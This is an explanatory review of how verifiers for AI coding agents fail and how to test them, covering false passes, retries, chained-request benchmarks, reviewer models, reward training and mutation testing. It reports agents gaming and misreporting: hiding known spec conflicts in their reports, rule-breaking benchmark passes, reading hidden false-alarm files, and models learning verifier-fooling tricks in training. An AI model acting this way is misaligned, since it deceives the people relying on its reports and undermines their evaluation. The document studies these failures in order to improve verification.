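Obedience also doesn't explain why an agent would stay silent about the conflict. An agent that believes the test overrules the specification can follow the test and still mention the conflict, as Kimi K3 usually did. In 159 of Ozer and Nti's 467 cases, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning but left it out of its report or described the code as following the specification. Gemini 3.6 Flash accounted for 98 of them. These cases are the best evidence of concealment in any of the experiments. But some may reflect a habit of writing short, positive reports, and one of the two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models tested.

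### Benchmark scores without solved tasks

Some benchmark scores include passes that agents obtained without solving the task as intended. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined passes on SWE-Bench Pro and classed a share of them as rule violations. The share ranged from 0% to 73% across models and was lower for each developer's later model, falling from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 73% for Claude Fable 5 to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. However, the samples were small (36 to 104 tasks per model).

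Such runs can make a model's ability very hard to measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts runs that break the rules as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. The Decoder reports that METR considers neither figure reliable.

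## What does an undetected false pass cost?

An undetected false pass does little harm if the work ends there and someone soon notices the fault. It does more harm when an agent keeps trying until an attempt passes, when later work builds on the faulty code, or when a developer uses the result to train a model. How often any of this happens depends on the verifier and on how much incorrect work reaches it.

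### How likely is passing work to be correct?

Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, r the rate at which correct work passes, and f the rate at which wrong work passes. Correct passes make up pr of all attempts and false passes (1 − p)f, so the chance that passing work is correct is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose r = 0.95 and f = 0.20. The table applies the formula to 1,000 attempts.

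| Correct attempts | Correct and passing | Wrong and passing | Share of passing work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (p = 0.5) | 475 | 100 | 83% |
| 100 (p = 0.1) | 95 | 180 | 35% |

Both rows use the same verifier. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by r/f, which is 4.75 here, so the odds after a pass depend on the odds before it. For the self-tests in FeatureArc, r/f was only about 1.1, so a pass would raise a 50% chance that the work is correct to about 52%.

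When most attempts are wrong, reducing false passes helps far more than reducing false rejections. At p = 0.1, raising r from 0.95 to 1 increases the share of passing work that is correct only from 35% to 36%, but halving f increases it to 51%. To reach 90%, f would have to fall to about 1.2%. Harder tasks lower p, so a team that gives them to its agents needs a stricter verifier to keep its passes equally reliable.

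The benchmark audits retested accepted patches, so they measured the share of passing work that was wrong, not f. By the formula, that share would be higher for weaker agents even with the same tests and the same f, because more of their attempts are wrong.

### Trying until something passes

Agents and the software around them often discard a failed attempt and try again. For a fixed task with independent attempts, each attempt passes with probability q = pr + (1 − p)f, and the chance that at least one of K attempts passes is

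1 − (1 − q)^K.

A passing attempt is correct with probability pr/q, regardless of K. With p = 0.1 and the same verifier, q is 0.275, so a single attempt passes 27.5% of the time. Ten attempts produce a pass 96% of the time, but the passing work is still correct only 35% of the time. Ten attempts would therefore deliver correct code in 33% of cases and wrong code in 63%, compared with 9.5% and 18% for a single attempt. Most of the passes gained by retrying are false.

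Across a mixture of tasks, later passes are even less reliable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain this with a model of easy and hard tasks. An agent usually solves an easy task within a few attempts, so a task that is still unsolved is probably hard, and hard tasks produce more wrong attempts. They estimated the model's values from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. In their estimates, 58% of tasks were easy, and an attempt was correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. Correct work always passed, and wrong work passed 25% of the time. Those values give the following results:

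| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard, given earlier rejections | Chance that a pass is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |
| After many rejections | Nearly 100% | 37% |

The table also suggests when the agent should stop. If wrong code does as much harm as correct code does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while a pass is more likely to be right than wrong, so the agent should stop after two attempts. If wrong code does twice as much harm, it should stop after one. If the harm is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt isn't worth making, although this model assumes computing time is free.

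Stroebl and colleagues also tested the idea on real code, sampling 200 solutions per HumanEval problem from most models. They used the original tests as the verifier and judged correctness with a much larger set. One solution was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned 2.5 into 2, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For some models, code that passed the original tests was right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy. When wrong code was assumed to do four times as much harm as correct code did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

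The best number of attempts varied a lot when the cost of a false pass was lower. False passes rose steeply with retries for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The models are old and the problems are short. The attempts are also independent samples, whereas a coding agent usually reads the failure and edits its last attempt, which might fix the real fault or fit the code more closely to the test.

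False rejections are less of a problem with repeated attempts, because another correct attempt may pass. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, 24 of the 28 verifier defects were of this kind. But if a test rejects every correct solution, as it might when it checks for a name the task doesn't state, retrying won't help unless the agent guesses what the test requires.

### Twenty requests in a row

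A false pass can also affect later requests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* introduces BOBA-Bench, which measures this with 280 chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request asks for a change that the project's developers once made and comes with hidden tests based on the developers' own. The agent starts a new conversation for each request but continues from the code it left after the previous one. After every request, a grader runs the hidden tests for all requests so far. The agent is never shown the results, and the next request follows even if tests fail.

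The researchers ran ten agents eight times on each chain. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (67%) and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest (39%).

That drop could occur even if errors didn't spread. If each of 20 requests had an independent 95% chance of success, all of them would succeed only 36% of the time (0.95^20). The agents passed every request at its own step, without breaking anything, in 39% of chains, which is close to that figure. The 51% is higher because agents sometimes repaired earlier damage before the end of the chain. Showing that an undetected error harms later work requires a comparison that holds the next request fixed.

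Errors in the chains usually persisted. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point on the agents' first attempts, only 27% ever passed again. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed their own hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%).

Many of the errors broke older features. In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the new request's tests all passed and only earlier behaviour broke, so a grader that checked just the new feature would have accepted the work. For example, in cleo, a Python library for command-line programs, request 8 asked for three decorators (markers placed above a function), each of which had to register a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 implemented them correctly. Request 9 asked for the decorators to work together on one function. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 saw that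 the latest commit had only just added them and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. After its edit, two of the decorators did nothing when used alone. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing through the remaining 11 requests.

### Agent-written code or unchecked code?

Later requests might fail because agents write code that is hard to extend, even when it is correct. To test this, researchers gave agents the same next request on two versions of the project, one written by the developers and one by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, success on the agent's version ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' version, and averaged about one point lower. Agent code that had passed the hidden tests was therefore nearly as good a base for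 later requests as the developers' code.

This comparison may make the agents look slightly better than they are. It includes only points that an agent could reach with every earlier request passing, which probably excludes the hardest code. The researchers also removed 14 chains in which a model passed a hidden test when starting from the developers' code but failed it when starting from its own. They concluded, plausibly, that those tests depended on details of the developers' implementation, but removing the chains also narrows the measured gap.

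Undetected errors had a much larger effect. In a separate set of runs, the researchers let five agents continue after wrongly submitting a request as complete. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the old error couldn't count twice. For three of the models, they also ran the same next requests on the developers' code, because requests that follow a failure may be harder.

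| Model | Next request failed after a verified pass | Next request failed after an undetected error | Same requests failed on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | Not measured |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | Not measured |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison. An undetected error raised the failure rate by 8.7 percentage points for Fable 5, 15.0 for GPT-6 Astra and 19.4 for Kimi K3. Fable 5's estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. About half of Fable 5's gap between the first two columns came from harder requests, but none of Kimi K3's did.

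Failure rates rose further as errors accumulated. Fable 5 failed 8% of later requests when the code had no known error and 93% when it had five or more. Part of that rise comes from difficult chains, which collect more errors and would go badly anyway, so the extra errors don't explain all of it.

### Can another model catch the error?

A user could ask a second model to review each change. The researchers tested this with ten models as reviewers. They took 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Reviewers could write and run tests, and they didn't know who had written the code.

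Reviewers were right only 53% of the time on average. The table shows four of them, and the last column uses the formula above with p = 0.5.

| Reviewer | Accepted wrong code | Rejected correct code | Chance that accepted code is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 51% |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted most of the code they reviewed. The three GPT models rejected far more, but they rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. They also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with only 37% to 52% of other models'.

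These errors were hard to find. Each wrong implementation had already satisfied the agent that wrote it, and some had broken behaviour from an earlier request, which a reviewer judging a single request could easily miss. The results suggest that a second model's approval adds little when the first has already tested its work, but they don't show that models are useless at spotting ordinary bugs.

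### One message that verification failed

The researchers then told the agent whenever required hidden tests were failing after any request but the last. The agent received the specification and a message that external verification had failed, with no reason given, and had one chance to repair the work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and seven of the ten were statistically distinguishable from zero.

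The message itself seems to have caused the improvement. When the researchers restarted three models on the same broken code without the message, the next request failed about as often as before or slightly more often. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke working behaviour by 3 to 9 percentage points. Each repair took place in a new conversation, where the agent had to rediscover what it had done.

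Later work seemed to recover if a repair succeeded. In the earlier runs with five agents, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. Part of this difference may be a selection effect, since the errors that agents repaired were probably easier and in easier projects.

Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating the message. GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its errors after one bare message and 46% when the message also listed the failing tests. It needed about four bare messages to match that, and eight brought it to only 54%. Kimi K3's results were similar. The names helped even more when each repair started in a new conversation, raising Claude Opus 5.5's repair rate from 17% to 45%. However, its repairs also broke other tests more often, in 12% of rounds instead of 7%, apparently because it changed more code.

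All these messages came from the same hidden tests that later scored the work, so they were always right by the benchmark's standard. A real verifier would miss some errors, and the agent would then continue as it did when it received no message. The gains are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a team should expect from its own tests.

### Random false alarms

Real verifiers also reject some correct work. To measure the effect, the researchers took 100 chains and sent the failure message after a random share of correct submissions, while still reporting every real failure. Each chain ran in a single conversation and ended if a repair left the request failing.

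| Correct submissions rejected | Chains completed by GPT-6 Astra | Chains completed by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No verification at all | 49% | 44% |
| None | 64% | 60% |
| 10% | 64% | 58% |
| 20% | 58% | 54% |
| 30% | 61% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 49% |
| 50% | 53% | 47% |

An occasional false alarm did little harm. The agents usually changed something, but their code still passed about 97% of the time. Even when half of all correct submissions triggered a false alarm, completion was still higher than without verification, though only by 3 or 4 points.

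False alarms did more damage when each repair began in a new conversation, because the agent then had to fix working code without remembering how it had written it. When one in ten correct submissions was rejected, false alarms broke working code in 4% to 11% of cases, depending on the model, compared with less than 2% on average in a continuous conversation. GPT-5.6 completed 41% of chains under these conditions and 49% with no verification, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't finished these runs for several models.

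The experiment's own verifier was also flawed at first, because the agents could read the files that listed the planned false alarms. GPT-5.6 opened at least one of these files in 13 to 19 of every 100 attempts. In that version, it left its work unchanged after 11% of false alarms, compared with 1% when the researchers hid the files and repeated the experiment.

### How far BOBA-Bench generalises

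All the projects are in Python, and half had fewer than about 425 lines of code when their first chain began. Among twenty requests, the longest sequence in which each request uses code from an earlier one is typically only about six requests long.

Language models wrote the specifications from the developers' tests and other models checked them, but people had not yet reviewed them. One specification in five remained unsolved after two models had made up to 16 attempts at it in advance. Agents passed those only slightly less often than the rest, so the unsolved specifications don't explain the low completion rate.

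Some of the fixed hidden tests appear to be unfair. A model judge re-examined the doubtful cases among 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 of the failures (17% of the total) to tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. For nearly all the failed requests, another attempt had passed, so passing was possible, but the tests could still have been unfair. If some of the code marked wrong was correct, the agents and the reviewers both did better than their scores suggest. Real errors may also do more harm than measured, because correct code that failed an unfair test was counted as an error but would probably do less damage to later requests.

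A good check costs far less to run than the work it checks. The researchers estimated the computing cost of one check at about a tenth of a cent, while an agent's model use for a whole chain averaged $9 to $22. The estimate leaves out the cost of writing and maintaining the tests, which is probably most of the expense for a real team.

### When verdicts become training rewards

Developers also use verdicts to train models, and a false pass can then affect everything the model does later. In the simplest method, developers train the model to imitate attempts that pass. With the verifier from the first example and p = 0.1, 65% of those training examples would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that such errors limit what developers can gain from data made by weaker models, but they didn't test this.

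*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* instead has the model make many attempts, scores each with a verifier, and makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, correct work earns r on average and wrong work earns f. The difference between them is

J = r − f.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as natural selection, in which recurring approaches to a problem become more common if they earn more reward than the others. In that model, correct solutions spread if J is above zero, and wrong ones spread if it is below. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial random verifier errors showed the predicted change at J = 0, including on held-out problems. The verifier in the first example has J = 0.75, so if its errors were random, they would slow learning without reversing it.

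Real verifiers often make the same errors repeatedly rather than at random. A test that never checks for invalid dates will accept every solution that mishandles them, and the model can learn to produce such solutions. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments with repeatable errors. Some errors only delayed learning, but others left the model stuck at lower performance or made training collapse. The verifier's initial error rate didn't fully explain which of these happened.

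The two results seem to conflict, since a verifier with few errors at the start should have a J well above zero. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are correct and pass 95% of the time, 69% are ordinary wrong answers that never pass, and 1% use a trick that always passes. At first, only 1.4% of wrong attempts pass and J is about 0.94, so the verifier looks excellent. But the trick earns 1.00 and correct work earns 0.95. In a simple model of selection, the ratio of tricks to correct solutions changes with training time t as

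ratio(t) = (1/30) × e^(0.05t).

Ordinary wrong answers decline relative to correct ones at a rate of 0.95, 19 times as fast as the trick gains on correct ones, so training would look successful for some time. The trick overtakes correct work at about t = 68 and eventually replaces it, while the average reward keeps rising. False rejections contribute to this outcome, because the trick would earn no more than a correct solution if the verifier accepted all correct work.

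A real model may never find such a trick, or may find it too rarely for training to reinforce it. But Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that false passes a model can learn to trigger can cause a plateau or collapse, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low. A model also learned to fool the specially trained checker that Huang and colleagues tried.

Measuring a verifier's accuracy in advance still has some value. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* cites a 2025 study in which more accurate model-based verifiers tended to produce better results in mathematics training. That correlation can hold on average even if one exploitable error sometimes makes an accurate verifier fail badly. Training also changes the answers the verifier receives, so developers would need to measure its error rate again on the model's newer answers.

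## How can a verifier be tested before anyone relies on it?

Developers can test a verifier by running it on submissions they already know to be right or wrong and checking its verdicts. A *positive control* is a correct submission, which the verifier should accept, and a *negative control* is a wrong one, which it should reject. A handful of controls will expose many common faults, but they can't show how the verifier will judge a submission unlike any of them.

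### Five controls on one task

Take the leap-year repair again. Suppose a first verifier calls the repaired function for 1900 and 2024 and checks both answers. Four submissions and a repeat run are enough to test it:

- The reference solution must pass. If it fails, the environment may be broken or the oracle wrong, and other rejections mean little until someone finds out which.
- An empty submission, which leaves the faulty function unchanged, must fail. If it passes, the verifier probably never checks the repair.
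- A nearly correct submission, which treats no century year as a leap year, must fail. If it passes, a test case is missing.
- A correct submission in a different form, which calls Python's own `calendar.isleap`, must pass. If it fails, the verifier demands a detail that the task doesn't.
- Repeated runs on the same submission must agree. If they don't, the verdict depends on something other than the work.

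The table compares three versions of the verifier on the four submissions.

| Submission | Required verdict | Tests 1900 and 2024 | Also searches the code for "% 400" | Tests 1900, 2024 and 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Empty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Nearly correct | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Correct, different form | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |

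The text search in the second version rejects the nearly correct submission, but it also rejects the library call, which is correct. A developer who tried only the nearly correct submission as a control would think the problem was solved.

Agreement between repeated runs is weaker evidence that a verifier is reliable than it looks. A verifier that tested ten random years from 1600 to 2400 would catch the nearly correct function only if it drew 1600, 2000 or 2400, which happens in about 4% of runs. Three runs would all accept the wrong function about 89% of the time.

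### Mutation testing

Writing nearly correct submissions by hand is slow. *Mutation testing* generates them automatically by making small changes to working code, such as replacing ≤ with ≥. Each changed program is called a *mutant*. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) explains that tests "kill" a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and that a surviving mutant may point to a gap in the tests. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

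Here is the reference solution for the leap-year task, followed by four mutants:

```python
def is_leap_year(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

| Change | Tests of 1900 and 2024 | With a test of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| `% 100 != 0` becomes `% 100 == 0` | Killed | Killed |
| `or` becomes `and` | Killed | Killed |
| `400` becomes `800` | Survives | Killed |
| `400` becomes `16` | Survives | Survives |

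The last mutant behaves the same as the original program, because a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. No test can kill it, so a suite can score 75% here without missing anything. Someone has to inspect the surviving mutants to determine whether the suite has a gap.

The method also works on the verifier itself. A developer deletes one of its checks and runs the controls again. If no verdict changes, the controls weren't testing that check.

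Benchmark maintainers can use mutants before any agent has attempted a task. *Probe to Generate* (2026) creates mutants by changing a repair task's reference patch, then writes tests to catch the ones that the existing tests miss. On real agents' patches, the new tests exposed substantially more wrong patches than *UTBoost* had. The two sets of wrong patches barely overlapped, so each method was evidently missing many.

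Mutation testing assumes that the original code is right. A test suite whose expected values came from buggy code can kill nearly every mutant of that code and still require the buggy behavior. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a replication with tests from 11 models, found the scores informative when the code could be assumed free of bugs and the aim was to catch later mistakes. An agent checking its own new code can't make that assumption.

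### Differential testing

*Differential testing* runs two implementations on the same inputs and looks for different answers. It needs no list of expected values, so it can cover far more inputs:

```python
differ = [y for y in range(1, 10000)
          if is_leap_year(y) != calendar.isleap(y)]
```

The original faulty function differs from Python's in 75 of these years, and the nearly correct one differs in 24. The same approach works for larger programs. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, one agent built a set of tools for programming industrial controllers. The researchers compared the tools' behaviour with that of a reference interpreter on 300 random programs, and the two matched on 298.

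A difference between the two versions doesn't establish which one is wrong, or whether either is, as the comparison of SWE-bench patches with the developers' fixes showed. Comparing them also can't reveal a mistake that both share.

None of these methods finds a requirement that is missing from both the tests and the reference. Suppose the user also wants an error for negative years. The reference solution and `calendar.isleap` agree, because both return true for −4. All five controls give the required verdicts, and mutation testing can't break a rule that nobody implemented. To find the missing requirement, someone has to compare the verifier with the original request.

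*SpecGuard* (2026) automates part of that comparison. One agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification that a computer can run. Another agent translates the tests into the same formal language. The system then tries to prove that any program meeting the specification must fail at least one test. A proof shows that the tests conflict with the generated specification, but the tests may still be right if the first agent misread the description.

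### Testing the official verifiers

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a system in which coding agents write verifiers. To score the results they needed verdicts they could trust, so they first tested the official verifiers of the benchmarks they meant to use. They relied on an official verdict only if the task got through a series of gates:

1. The official verifier accepts the reference solution in the researchers' own environment.
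2. It accepts some of the prepared submissions and rejects others.
3. Deleting one of its checks changes the verdict on at least one submission.
4. Where a verdict contradicts the intended one, a person decides whether the submission or the verifier is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs agree.

The researchers ran all five gates on SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, but only the first, second and fourth on two benchmarks of terminal work. The first gate alone removed half of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks. The reference solution failed on 22 and got no verdict on ten, and one environment didn't build. The researchers treated these as problems with their own set-up.

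They also audited three benchmarks that they didn't use for scoring. Running real submissions confirmed these defects:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a nearly correct submission; on 24 more, an empty one passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed |
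| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 usable of 66 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 usable of 70 | 3 accept a defective output |

Most of the defects made the verifier too lenient. One evaluator in Agents' Last Exam compares five totals and never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Another searches an analysis script for five text patterns and accepts a solution whose survival times are random numbers.

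The DeepSWE figure may be too high, since a patch can lose a block of changes without breaking anything the task requires. Zhang and colleagues checked this by hand on Terminal-Bench. The official tests accepted 44 altered results, and 34 of those still met every requirement.

τ²-bench never rejected a correct submission in a different form, but these alternatives were only the reference with something harmless added, such as an extra lookup. A solution that took another route might have fared worse.

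Faults suspected from reading the code were much less reliable than confirmed defects. For Agents' Last Exam, a model reported 723 suspected faults, and only 158 survived a second model's attempt to refute them. The researchers then ran counterexamples for 70 suspected faults, confirming 36 and refuting two. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks.

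### Unreachable thresholds and shared mistakes

The audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* found 28 verifier defects, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

Some of the faulty verifiers had passing thresholds that nobody could meet by following the instructions. Suppose a task asks for the area under the curve x² from 0 to 1, calculated with ten trapezoids, and the verifier accepts an error of at most 0.1%. Ten trapezoids give 0.335, which is 0.5% off the exact area of 1/3, so an agent that follows the instructions will fail. If the reference solution uses the exact formula instead, it will pass, and running it won't reveal the fault.

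To find such cases, the researchers solved every case by the method in the specification and recorded the resulting error. On the first pass, four tolerances were tighter than the prescribed methods could meet. They deleted one case.

Agreement among independent submissions was another useful signal. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which turned out to include a scale factor that the specification never defined. But the majority can be wrong. Four submissions once agreed on an area that differed from the correct reference. The program that generated the answers had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, while the grading code had not.

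Running the reference implementation through the verifier could not expose its errors when the expected answers came from that same implementation. One timing error went unnoticed until three models produced identical logs that were one step earlier than the reference. The specification's worked example also contradicted the reference, so calculating one answer by hand would have caught the error.

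The two false passes had simpler causes. One criterion required 90% of 13 circuit designs to be correct, so 12 were enough, and a design with a proven error got through. The other false pass was on the task that never required an equation solver. A 134-line program passed by copying formulas from the specification and reporting its own numerical error as zero. The verifier accepted that number, although it could have recalculated the error from the submitted results.

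### Verifiers that agents write

Most tasks outside benchmarks come without a verifier, so a natural idea is to have an agent write one. In *Veritas*, the agent receives the task and its starting environment, but no reference solution, official tests or submissions. The system adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- A list of the evidence that the verifier will have when it runs. On τ²-bench this is the conversation and the database before and after it. On Terminal-Bench it is only the files left at the end.
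- A library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, for requirements that a task leaves unstated. The agent uses it only when the verifier can see the conversation.
- Nine short principles, such as using the loosest comparison that still separates correct work from wrong work.

If the database can settle a question, the verifier must check the database, not what the agent wrote. In one banking task, the researchers deleted the step that records a customer's identity check. The conversation still contained the customer's date of birth, and a verifier from the unmodified agent accepted that as proof. The *Veritas* verifier looked for the database record and rejected the run. If no available evidence can settle a requirement, the agent should leave it unchecked rather than invent a test.

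Zhang and colleagues measured how often each verifier agreed with the official verdict, using *Cohen's kappa*. This corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if the two verifiers passed work at their usual rates but independently.

Suppose 30 of 100 submissions are correct. A verifier that rejects everything agrees with the labels 70% of the time, but chance agreement is also 70%, so κ is 0. Another verifier accepts 20 of the correct submissions and 5 of the wrong ones. It agrees 85% of the time, chance agreement is 60%, and κ is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. Perfect agreement gives 1.

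The comparison covered seven unmodified agent programs, all running the model GLM-5.2. *Veritas* is OpenCode with the three additions. A missing verdict counted as wrong.

| Agent program | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Veritas* | 0.787 | 0.720 | 0.465 | 0.548 |
| Claude Code | 0.726 | 0.557 | 0.238 | 0.144 |
| Codex CLI | 0.688 | 0.599 | 0.387 | 0.351 |
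| OpenCode | 0.563 | 0.678 | 0.336 | 0.474 |
| Hermes | 0.287 | 0.503 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| pi | 0.238 | 0.693 | 0.048 | −0.201 |
| Terminus 2 | 0.185 | 0.518 | −0.043 | 0.165 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.164 | 0.396 | 0.022 | 0.084 |

*Veritas* came first on all four benchmarks, by 0.03 to 0.08. Those leads are small, given that each configuration ran once and two runs of unmodified Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083. The researchers had also developed the system on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks, though not on the other two. On two further benchmarks, where the verifier chooses the better of two responses, *Veritas* tied for first on one and came a close second on the other.

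The result also depends on the model. *Veritas* beat the vendor's own agent program with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it lost to Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol on all three benchmarks that gave usable results.

Some of the low scores reflect missing verdicts. On Terminal-Bench, when pi gave a verdict, its agreement was the highest of any program (0.671), but it gave none for 67 of its 189 submissions.

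The verifiers that the agents did deliver erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the *Veritas* verifiers rejected the empty submission on 97% of tasks but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain at most seven of the 18 cases where a reference solution was not accepted. More information can make this problem worse. Without the nine principles, *Veritas* scored 0.250 on τ²-bench, well below plain OpenCode, because the agent wrote more checks, which rejected more correct work.

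### Can agents write reliable verifiers?

Three benchmarks from October 2026 suggest that they can't yet, although the benchmarks seem to disagree about what goes wrong.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Acceptance of correct work | Detection of wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifierBench | Task and environment | 21–70% of correct submissions | 79–96% of wrong submissions |
| SpecGuardBench | Specification, code and a reference implementation | No false alarm on 73–85% of tasks | Violation caught on 65–82% of tasks |
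| TestSuiteBench | Specification only | 74–96% of individual tests pass on the reference | 19–56% of planted faults caught |

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write a verifier for each of 222 tasks and ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden submissions. Every model was better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 95% of wrong submissions but accepting only 67% of correct ones. Rejecting correct work was also the main error in *Veritas*, but three researchers worked on both studies, so the agreement isn't fully independent.

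Yin and colleagues analysed records for nine models and found that about nine in ten false rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything. A single positive control, meaning a solution known to be correct, would expose such a verifier, but the agents had no reference solution and had to write their own. The researchers closely inspected 16 faulty verifiers. In eight cases, the agent submitted the verifier without getting a correct solution to pass. In the other eight, the agent had tested a correct solution, but only in a form that the faulty check allowed. One verifier for a bank task had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup, and it rejected all nine correct submissions.

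*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working implementation to look at, which probably explains why they raised fewer false alarms. The agents' checks had to catch a violation that the project's own tests miss, while accepting the reference and at least one correct alternative. No agent met all these requirements on more than 63% of the 291 tasks.

A reference implementation can also mislead agents. The researchers repeated 100 tasks with the faulty implementation presented as the reference, while still instructing agents to follow the specification. Success fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught the violation on 33% of these tasks, down from 66%, and rejected the correct implementation on 31%, up from 4%. It had often based its checks on whichever code it was shown.

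In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found weak tests, whereas the other two studies found strict ones. Agents wrote complete test suites for 165 command-line programs. Claude Opus 5 did best, and 96% of its tests passed on the reference program, but its suites caught only 55.5% of the planted faults. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a search command with only one file, so it missed a planted fault that made the command ignore a second file. Giving Sol the working program to experiment with raised the share of valid tests from 94% to 98% but hardly changed the share of faults caught.

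The apparent conflict arises partly because Egashira and colleagues discarded every test that failed on the reference before they counted the faults caught. Nobody could do that in ordinary use, where one invalid test is enough to reject a correct program. If each test had an independent 96% chance of being valid, a suite of 100 would accept a correct program only about 2% of the time. So these suites probably missed too many faults and also rejected too many correct programs.

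The wrong submissions also differed in how hard they were to detect. VerifierBench includes empty and half-finished work, while most of the faults in TestSuiteBench fail exactly one of typically several hundred reference tests. TestSuiteBench derives its specifications, tests and mutants from the reference program, so they share its bugs.

### When is a stricter test worth it?

A stricter test trades false passes for false rejections. Suppose a new check rejects another 10% of wrong submissions and another 2% of correct ones. That sounds like a good trade, but it depends on how much of the work is correct to begin with. Out of 1,000 submissions:

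| Correct submissions | Additional wrong work rejected | Additional correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 10 |
| 900 | 10 | 18 |

With a strong agent, the same check rejects more good work than bad. It is still worth adding if a false pass does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a false rejection, which is plausible for a security patch or a result that later work will build on. An agent can often recover from an occasional false rejection, as in BOBA-Bench, but on a leaderboard it loses the point with no chance to respond.

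A check that follows from the requirement avoids much of this trade-off. In the leap-year example, testing the year 2000 catches the nearly correct function without rejecting correct ones, while searching for "% 400" catches it but also rejects correct solutions written another way. Running both checks on a correct solution written in a different form reveals this difference, and developers probably leave out that control most often.

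### Publishing the results

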